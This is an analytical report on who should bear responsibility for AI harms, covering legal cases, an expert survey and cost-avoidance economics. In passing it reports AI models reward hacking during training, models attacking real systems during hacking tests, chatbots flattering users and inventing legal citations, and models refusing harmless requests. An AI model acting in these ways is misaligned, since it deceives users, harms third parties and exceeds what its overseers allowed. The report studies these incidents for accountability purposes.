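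Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Between 2013 and 2015 it used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, and demanded repayment along with penalties of up to four times the amount. When the state reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone, it found that 93% involved no fraud. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took their tax refunds.

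Both systems followed simpler rules than a modern AI model, so we can infer little about current products from their error rates. But the people affected had accepted no terms and had no settings to change. The same was true of the rental applicant in the letting agency example and of people whose photographs strangers altered with Grok.

Job applicants may not know that software has assessed them. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination, which the company denies. In 2024 a federal judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If he wins on that theory, a developer could not avoid responsibility simply because its customers made the final decisions.

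A third party may take every reasonable step and still be unsafe. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman identified as Doe, who says ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If these allegations are true, it was up to OpenAI to act next, because Doe had no control over his account.

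### Harm too small for one person to see

A chatbot's flattery can cause harm without any individual user noticing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a billion people each have 500 conversations a year with a chatbot, and it wrongly agrees with them in 5% of those conversations. An update then raises the rate to 5.1%.

- One user gets 25.5 flattering answers a year instead of 25. Chance alone would often move her total up or down by about five, so she can't detect the change, even if she recognises every case.
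- All users together get 500 million more flattering answers a year.
- If one in 100,000 of those leads to serious harm, such as someone giving up a medicine they need, the update seriously harms 5,000 people a year.

The developer could detect the change by testing each version on a million conversations. It would expect about 50,000 flattering answers from the old version and 51,000 from the new one, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 600. The developer would need a reasonably consistent way to recognise flattery but would not need to catch every case.

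Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI also explained that the small number of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

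Many people noticed this flattery because it was extreme, and their complaints helped get the update withdrawn. Users can therefore help expose a large change. A smaller one might have stayed in place for months, particularly since people tend to enjoy flattery and, as Shi and colleagues found, often fail to recognise it.

When many people rely on the same source, one error can mislead all of them at once. Suppose ten million people want to know the deadline for claiming a tax refund. If each consults a separate source and 1% of the sources are wrong, about 100,000 people get the wrong date. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everyone the same answer and has a 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 99% chance that nobody gets the wrong date and a 1% chance that all ten million do. The average number of people misled is the same in both cases, but the worst case is 100 times larger with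 the chatbot.

In that worst case, checking with a friend doesn't help, because the friend got the same wrong date from the same chatbot. Real chatbots vary their answers and some look things up, so fewer users would get the same wrong answer than in this example. But chatbots from different companies could also share an error if their models learned from the same mistaken web pages. A developer or regulator can look for shared errors by asking many models the same questions, whereas each user sees only her own answer.

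Flattery and shared errors are examples of the aggregate harms that Mühlhoff described, and so is the electricity that data centres use.

### Choices made before release

Some of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began in training. Developers train models partly by rewarding successful answers, and a model can learn to get the reward by cheating. OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The training reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it in the hacking tests.

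Testing can also miss a problem. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct as serious as what it later found in its hacking tests. In July it had accepted that the Claude models attacked real systems because they believed everything was simulated, but after more analysis it concluded that they had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real.

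Anthropic then built a simulated version of the most worrying case. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in that case, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain some of the improvement. The simulation may be a poor guide to what the models would do elsewhere. Still, the drop is large, and it didn't require users to learn or do anything.

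The decision to release a model can matter as much as its training. The Lines lawsuit alleges that Altman overruled OpenAI's safety team to release GPT-4o ahead of competitors, and that the company squeezed months of safety testing into a week. No court has established this. Even if it is true, more time would not have been enough without the right tests, as Anthropic's experience shows. But a company that allows only a week for testing has less chance to investigate a tester's suspicion, and users can't reverse the decision to release the model.

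Users do have some influence on training, because developers learn from their ratings. OpenAI said that relying more on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery in the 2025 update. It would be odd to blame users for this, since they were saying which answers they liked and OpenAI decided how much those ratings counted.

### How 272 experts divide responsibility

The broadest evidence on who should deal with AI's risks comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts conducted over three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. These experts considered 24 risks, including fraud, discrimination, loss of privacy, unemployment and cyberattacks, and rated only those within their expertise.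 For each risk, they rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable each of seven groups was and how responsible each was for addressing it.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 to 5 on most of them. Users were rated at most moderately responsible, and people affected by AI, who may not use it themselves, received 2 to 3 on most risks. For vulnerability, users and affected people received 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, while developers of general-purpose AI typically received 3 to 4. One expert warned that assigning responsibility to affected people "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

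Saeri and colleagues note that this gap between who is harmed most and who is mainly responsible for prevention is normal in other industries. Passengers suffer most when a plane crashes, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing crashes. Aviation also has compulsory standards and liability rules that make those responsible act, while the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

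The experts also estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe. The last column, added for this report, lists what one careful user could do about each.

| Risk | Average estimate of the chance of catastrophe | What one careful user could do |
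|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 21.5% | Almost nothing |
| Cyberattacks and weapons made with AI | 21.0% | Keep her own accounts secure |
| AI concentrating power in a few hands | 18.0% | Almost nothing alone |
| Developers or states racing one another | 16.6% | Almost nothing alone |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Check what she reads and passes on |

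Users' own care would matter more for overreliance and unsafe use, which the experts ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but eighth when they chose the risks that worried them most. They thought practical, cost-effective measures by companies and governments would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities to about 12%. The study included no scenario in which users became more careful, so it can't show how much that would help.

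These are opinions, and how the researchers asked for them affected the results. They defined responsibility partly as having the skills and resources to deal with a risk, so big developers and governments were always likely to score highly. They also defined consensus generously, requiring only that 90% of experts be within one point of the median. If the median was 4, experts who chose 3 and 5 counted as agreeing. The estimates of catastrophe are even less certain because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. Losses of $100 billion are also much easier to imagine than a million deaths, so experts who gave the same percentage may have had very different events in mind.

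The responsibility ratings are more useful than the estimates because they depend less on predicting the future. They show that a large group of specialists would hold developers and governments primarily responsible. They don't prove that users have no duties, since the specialists still assigned users moderate responsibility.

### Users as customers and citizens

People who use AI can also put pressure on the companies that make it. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon, just after the US government and Anthropic fell out over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models. Campaigners urged people to leave ChatGPT, and the data company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day. Within days, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance to the contract, and Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic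 and sloppy".

The boycott may have contributed to that change, but journalists and some AI researchers were also criticising the deal. A one-day jump in uninstalls also doesn't show how many people stayed away. Companies can give in before a boycott has cost them much. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts reported in newspapers between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott attracted more media attention.

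People can boycott a company only over something they know about, and OpenAI itself had announced the Pentagon deal. If California is right, the company did not disclose most of the incidents in which it lost control of its agents, so customers could not react to them. Tammy Dobbs couldn't take her business elsewhere either, because the customer was the state of Arkansas. Large business customers are better placed because they can demand test results before they sign a contract.

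Citizens can do more than customers about harm to third parties. For example, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI has pressed California's attorney general to revisit an agreement with OpenAI about its nonprofit commitments, according to the Economic Security Project. The four groups that prepared the complaint against five AI companies are also trying to change what developers do. But people who have never used a chatbot can also vote, campaign and complain to regulators, so the power of citizens is a poor argument for giving users special duties.

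A user's caution mainly protects that user, while collective action can change the product or the rules for everyone. A woman who stops asking a flattering chatbot for advice protects herself. If she and others persuade lawmakers to make developers test every update for flattery, they also protect people who have never thought about the problem. She can do both, and the four-year Australian study of climate behaviour suggests that individual action need not reduce collective action.

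Saeri and colleagues cite a warning that this kind of pressure may weaken. Companies and governments have to listen to people partly because they depend on them for work, purchases and consent, and AI could reduce that dependence. The events of 2026 don't yet support this prediction, since a boycott may have helped to change a military contract and an elected attorney general has taken OpenAI to court. For now, a more practical obstacle is that companies largely decide which incidents the public hears about.

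## When it is reasonable to hold users responsible

Users decide what to ask an AI system and whether to act on the answer, although they can't stop a developer's test from going wrong. Some of the arguments for holding them responsible for those decisions would still apply even if companies did everything their critics ask.

### The case for trusting users

Altman told the Senate in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to trust adults with its tools, and in a blog post that September he described the company's principle as "treat our adult users like adults". For example, he thought ChatGPT should not give instructions for suicide by default, but should help an adult write a story that depicts one. Adults already decide for themselves whether to drink, climb mountains or read extremist books. A company that vets their requests applies one set of values to hundreds of millions of people who disagree about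 which risks are worth taking.

This is a good reason to let people take risks they understand and mainly bear themselves. The novelist knows what she is asking for, but the flu patient in the earlier example did not choose to risk liver damage, because she didn't know the chatbot's answer was wrong. Freedom to use a product also doesn't release the maker from making it properly, just as a skydiver's acceptance of the danger of jumping doesn't excuse a carelessly packed parachute.

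Users also know why they are asking, and the company often doesn't. A nurse, a crime writer and a worried parent may all ask about the lethal dose of a medicine in identical words. If the company has to guess, it will turn away some people with good reasons and help some with bad ones. It is therefore fair to hold a user responsible for her purpose and for facts that only she has, such as what she left out of her question. But knowing why she asked doesn't enable her to judge whether the answer is correct.

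Another argument is that people take less care if someone else always pays. A lawyer could stop reading the cases she cites if her AI supplier paid every court fine. The supplier would then raise its prices, so careful customers would pay for careless ones. In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written for a case about Tesla's Autopilot, four business groups warn that manufacturers could end up insuring the public against every misuse of their products.

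Companies respond to the same incentive. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that if businesses could blame faulty AI for their mistakes, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with it. A developer whose contract limits damages to $100 also has less reason to delay a release for more testing. Users have some reason to be careful no matter who pays, because money doesn't undo an injury. Comparative fault works roughly like economists' standard model of accidents, in which both sides take reasonable care if each loses money for failing to do so.

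Companies that fear liability may also make their products too cautious. The Chamber's example is automatic braking for objects outside a car's lane, which in 2019 could have made cars brake for imaginary hazards and get hit from behind. Klyman likewise warns that strict enforcement of usage policies can obstruct researchers and block beneficial uses. But developers can measure excessive caution. Anthropic, for instance, tested how often its Claude 3 models refused harmless requests that they mistook for forbidden ones. A court or regulator can weigh the harm of such refusals. Many improvements don't involve refusing anything. Stopping a chatbot from inventing references, for example, makes it both safer and more useful.

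Privacy is a stronger argument for holding users responsible. If companies were responsible for everything their users did, they would have to monitor every conversation, and a false alarm could send the police to the home of someone writing a novel. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which Klyman describes, already require providers to act against users' illegal activities, for example by warning them or suspending their accounts.

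However, companies already monitor conversations. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that the suspect had earlier described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the chats, and the company had reviewed them and banned the account. It did not tell the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat. Holding the user responsible had not kept those chats private. Privacy is a good reason to set a high threshold for reporting people to the police and to limit how long companies keep conversations. But developers can test a model before release and train it to refuse practical help with violence without reading customers' messages, so privacy is a poor reason to excuse them from doing so.

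The arguments based on privacy and on the user's knowledge of her own purpose are the best of these, because they would still apply to a chatbot that never made a mistake.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists and judges have developed ways to decide who should take a precaution. The best-known formula comes from a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A tug's crew had mishandled the ropes holding a row of barges in New York Harbor, and one barge drifted away, hit a tanker and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

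Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the barge's owner should have taken a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. He found the owner partly at fault for not having someone on board during working hours, even though other people had set the barge adrift. So the injured party can also owe care. Comparing the burden with how much the precaution reduces the expected loss is more exact, since few precautions work every time.

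In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the law professor Guido Calabresi argued that the law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, pay for that harm. The court then doesn't have to work out whether a particular precaution was worthwhile, as it does under Hand's formula, but only which party is best placed to work that out and act on it. This matters for AI because a user seldom knows P, the chance that an answer will hurt her, while a developer can estimate it from millions of conversations.

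Suppose people ask a chatbot ten million questions a year about household cleaning. One answer in 20,000 wrongly recommends mixing products that give off a poisonous gas, and one in ten of those answers leads to an injury costing $20,000. That makes 50 injuries a year, or $1 million of harm. A user could check each answer against the labels in two minutes, which costs 50 cents if her time is worth $15 an hour. The developer could add a filter for dangerous mixtures for $200,000 a year, which would prevent 90% of the injuries. (The figures in this example and the next are invented.)

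For one question, the expected harm is ten cents, so a 50-cent check costs more than it saves even if it always works. By Hand's formula, a user who skips it isn't careless. The developer should add the filter, because it prevents $900,000 of harm for $200,000.

In another case, 100,000 self-employed builders use an AI system to prepare their tax returns. Each has a 5% chance of forgetting some cash income and paying a $1,000 penalty, an expected loss of $50. A builder can prevent this by checking his notebook for 15 minutes, which takes $10 worth of his time. The company would have to pay someone $100 per customer to go through bank records and ask about gaps, and might still miss the cash.

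| | Cleaning advice | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm a year | $1 million | $5 million |
| Cost if every user takes care | $5 million | $1 million |
| Cost if the company takes care | $0.2 million | $10 million |
| Cheapest cost avoider | The company | The user |

The builder should check his own notebook, and it would be intrusive and expensive for the company to do it for him. But the company can ask each customer whether he has included cash payments. Asking costs almost nothing and makes the builder more likely to check, so it is often best for both sides to take precautions.

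The $5 million that users would spend checking cleaning advice doesn't appear in the company's accounts. To the company, a notice telling people to check the label looks almost free, while the filter costs $200,000. A company that counts only its own costs can therefore choose the precaution that costs more overall, without any bad intentions.

### Five tests for a fair duty

Economics and ordinary ideas of fairness together suggest five tests for whether a duty should fall on users. Both are needed because the easiest precaution isn't always fair to demand.

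| Test | Question | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the user know about this risk, or could she easily find out in time? | Both |
| Control | Would her precaution change what happens? | Both |
| Capacity | Does she have the skill, time, tools and authority to take it? | Mainly fairness |
| Cost | Does it cost less than the harm it prevents, and less than other people's precautions would? | Economics |
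| Own part | Has whoever asks her to take care also taken reasonable precautions? | Fairness |

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) explains that philosophers usually treat knowledge and control as conditions for moral responsibility. People can still be responsible if they are themselves to blame for lacking either one, such as a surgeon who never reads the instructions for a new device. Economists care about knowledge and control because someone without them can't prevent the harm with reasonable effort or expense.

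The capacity users need depends on their role. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that a person who supervises an AI system's decisions must understand the system and its proposals, be able to weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time for a proper review. Buddeberg doubts that organisations can always find such people. If they can't, appointing a human supervisor gives them someone to blame without making the decisions safer.

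The tests conflict when the victim can easily prevent the harm. A woman could reduce the risk of someone making fake nude pictures of her by taking down every photograph of herself, which might take only ten minutes. A full accounting would also include what she loses by disappearing from public view. But even if the total were small, it would be unfair to demand this of her, because she has done nothing wrong and someone else is creating the danger.

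Efficiency and fairness can also conflict when a duty is based on the average user. If most people can check a summary of a contract in ten minutes, an economist may conclude that users should check, but this is unfair to someone who asked for the summary because she reads poorly. Setting different duties for professionals and the general public would remove some of this unfairness, but far from all of it.

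The hardest conflict arises when a company hasn't done its own part. Suppose a developer skips a cheap fix, and a user follows an answer she noticed looked wrong. On economic grounds she should have stopped, since that was easy whatever the developer had done. But it seems unfair for the developer to complain. Both judgments can be right, because her duty doesn't cancel the developer's.

A court that awards damages, however, has to decide whether to reduce her compensation. Reducing it gives future users more reason to be careful, but it also saves money for the developer that skipped the fix. The developer should usually bear the larger share of the loss in such a case, because its decision affects every user and hers affects only one.

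### Lawyers who file invented citations

Lawyers are the clearest example of users who should check AI output. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a Paris-based researcher, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It had about 712 decisions by the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026) reports that by 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, which means it had grown by an average of about five decisions a day since the end of 2025.

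The true number of fake citations is higher, because Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. However, many of the people in the database are not lawyers.

The penalties for lawyers have become much heavier:

- A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
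- An Ontario lawyer had to pay 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs to the Law Society. An expert called it the highest such figure in Canada, Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports.
- A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations, or AI inventions, in one lawyer's filings. The lawyer received a fine and a referral to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.
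- In December 2025, a federal court in Mississippi disqualified a lawyer from a case, imposed a fine and ordered an audit of all past filings, Charlotin records.

A lawyer's duty to check the citations she files passes all five tests. After three years of publicity, a lawyer who doesn't know that chatbots can invent cases has only herself to blame. She controls what she files, and she has the training and the databases to check it. At three minutes each, looking up 46 citations would take her less than two and a half hours, a small burden compared with the penalties. The court that demands the check has also done its part, because it didn't supply the chatbot and its judges have to read what she files.

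A lawyer's mistake can also hurt a client who never saw the filing. In a New Mexico appeal against a murder conviction, the client had far more to lose than the lawyer did. The state's highest court fined the lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in the appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

Companies that sell AI for legal research also share responsibility. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. Those rates are for older versions, but a lawyer who paid for reliable citations and received fake ones has a reasonable complaint against the seller. That doesn't excuse her to the court, because she had a duty to check the citations whichever product she used.

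Some judges consider whether a person was in a position to catch the error. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

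People who represent themselves are in a weaker position than lawyers. They can check whether a case exists, often with a free online search, but may not be able to tell whether it supports their argument. In two December 2025 cases that Charlotin lists, judges responded to such people with a warning and an admonishment. That seems right for a first mistake, because it would be harsh to expect a tenant fighting eviction alone to have a lawyer's skill, and after a warning she at least knows about the risk.

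A fair duty may not solve the problem. The number of cases has tripled since the end of 2025 despite the penalties. This doesn't prove that the penalties fail, because lawyers' use of AI has probably grown too, and nobody knows how many cases the penalties prevented. The Mississippi court found five other cases in which the same lawyer or firm had admitted misusing AI, even though the firm's lawyers had attended training.

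Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library. Courts could also have their electronic filing systems look up each citation and reject any document that cites a nonexistent case. One such system could catch most wholly invented cases for every judge in a state, leaving lawyers to check whether the real ones support their arguments.

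### Benavides v. Tesla

Responsibility is harder to divide when a person supervises a machine that usually works. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

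The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists many facts that the parties agreed on before the trial. McGee knew that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving and that it was his job to watch for stop signs. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's 45-mile-per-hour limit, and the car had warned him that its cruise control would not brake. If he had looked up, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. So he had the knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the crash, and leaving his phone on the floor would have done him no harm.

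Tesla had not done enough to prevent misuse. The owner's manual limited Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on county roads like this one. In the three months McGee owned the car, Autopilot recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got around a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive. Tesla had a record of this misuse but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. An expert for the victims thought a change Tesla made in a later recall would probably have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day, and so would "probably" have prevented the crash.

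Tesla had also encouraged drivers to expect more. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a 2016 advertisement showed a car driving itself and told viewers that the person behind the wheel was "only there for legal reasons", though the company had staged some of the footage. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the advertisement.

The judge dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation, leaving defective design and failure to warn, according to the law firm WSHB. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims. Judge Beth Bloom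 upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla has appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages. Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. Bloom compared them with the full $129 million in compensation, but the Chamber of Commerce argues that only Tesla's share should count. That would limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, and Tesla would still owe roughly $170 million in total.

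In its brief, the Chamber also attacks the finding that Tesla was at fault. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking, and that Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance. It calls the result an "innovation tax". The last point is worrying because a rule that punished companies for adding safety features would lead to more deaths. In another Autopilot case in 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages, partly because Tesla had followed industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers.

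But the jury could hold Tesla partly responsible without expecting a foolproof car. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a car whose hands-free driving system worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. Tesla also knew about McGee's inattention, and could have made a strikeout last longer instead of letting him end it by changing gear. The victims' experts conceded that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in an ordinary car too. That makes Tesla's contribution uncertain, which is a good reason for its share of the responsibility to be smaller than his.

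The main objection to blaming people like McGee comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In a 2019 article she described the human operator of an automated system as a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator, who had only limited control, absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot switched itself off and left confused pilots a few minutes to recover.

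McGee had much more control than those pilots, so Elish's objection doesn't fully fit his case, but it does apply to the months before the crash. People who supervise a system that nearly always works come to think it is safe to look away, and the US auto safety regulator found that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for a system that inspired so much confidence. It is fair to blame McGee for reaching for the phone, but Tesla had reason to expect that kind of inattention.

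The verdict was unusual because the victims were bystanders. If McGee himself had been hurt and sued Tesla, he would have recovered nothing in most states under the same division of fault, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The flu patient could lose her compensation in the same way.

### When everyone shares responsibility

Courts divide responsibility for harm that has already happened. Several philosophers think this leaves out a broader duty to change the conditions that produce harm. In 2006, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a "social connection model", using the example of clothing workers in sweatshops. She argued that everyone who contributes to an unjust system, including governments, factory owners and shoppers, shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. The workers aren't to blame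 for their conditions, but they share this responsibility because they know those conditions best and have the most reason to organise. In her model, how much each person should do depends partly on their power.

Buddeberg applies this model to AI and combines it with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that people share a duty to notice problems, discuss them and make sure someone works on solving them. One of her examples is the low-paid workers who label AI training data. A chatbot user can't improve their contracts by choosing her prompts carefully, but she can support their unions or campaign for stricter laws.

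Stahl, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Big tech, the state, or you?*, propose a more specific division of responsibility for addiction to generative AI, shared among governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society. They give companies a key role because companies have the most to gain. Individual users are not a separate group in this model, despite the "you" in the title. That is sensible for addiction, which weakens the self-control users would need to meet such a responsibility.

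Lang and colleagues address cases in which nobody seems to be at fault. They imagine a radiologist who suspects cancer but defers to an AI system with a better record than his own, and the system turns out to be wrong. They argue that clinicians, hospitals, programmers and their companies should each voluntarily take on some responsibility, even though none of them is strictly to blame. Anthropic did something similar after its hacking tests went wrong, approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. But because this responsibility is voluntary, a company facing a large claim will be tempted to withdraw from it.

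One worry about all these proposals is that a responsibility everyone shares won't be enforced against anyone. A 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané found a similar effect among strangers. When participants thought they alone could hear someone having a seizure, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. Companies and regulators should do better than strangers because they have defined roles. But De and colleagues found that AI companies write much more about sharing responsibility for safety than about who should face consequences.

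People may assume that a shared problem is being dealt with when nobody has been required to deal with it. Buddeberg's own article contains an example. She lists an EU directive on AI liability among the laws that already regulate AI, but that directive never became law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and abandoned it in 2025.

Young and Buddeberg can reply that they want shared responsibility to supplement individual liability, not replace it. Apel's version also includes a duty to see that specific people or institutions are given specific tasks. On this view, citizens are jointly responsible for getting good rules made, and those rules then determine who must do what. This is a good answer as long as the rules do get made and assign those tasks. Buddeberg's model is weakest on this point because it has no fixed authority to which people must answer, although she welcomes institutions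 such as the EU's AI Office.

Stahl and colleagues warn that AI companies which refuse responsibility could face costs like those tobacco companies faced. Tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 American states about $206 billion over 25 years in a 1998 settlement, but only after states had sued them. For decades before that, smokers, doctors and governments had shared responsibility for smoking, but this had not made the companies pay much.

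The law can also make shared responsibility easier to enforce. Under "joint and several liability", a victim can collect all her compensation from any one responsible party, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Florida has abolished this rule for most cases, so Tesla owed only its 33% of the compensation. Under the rule, Tesla could have owed most of the $129 million and would have had to recover McGee's share from him. The rule protects victims when a user is poor or anonymous, but a company that was 1% at fault might have to pay for everything. Some states therefore apply it only to parties above a set share of fault.
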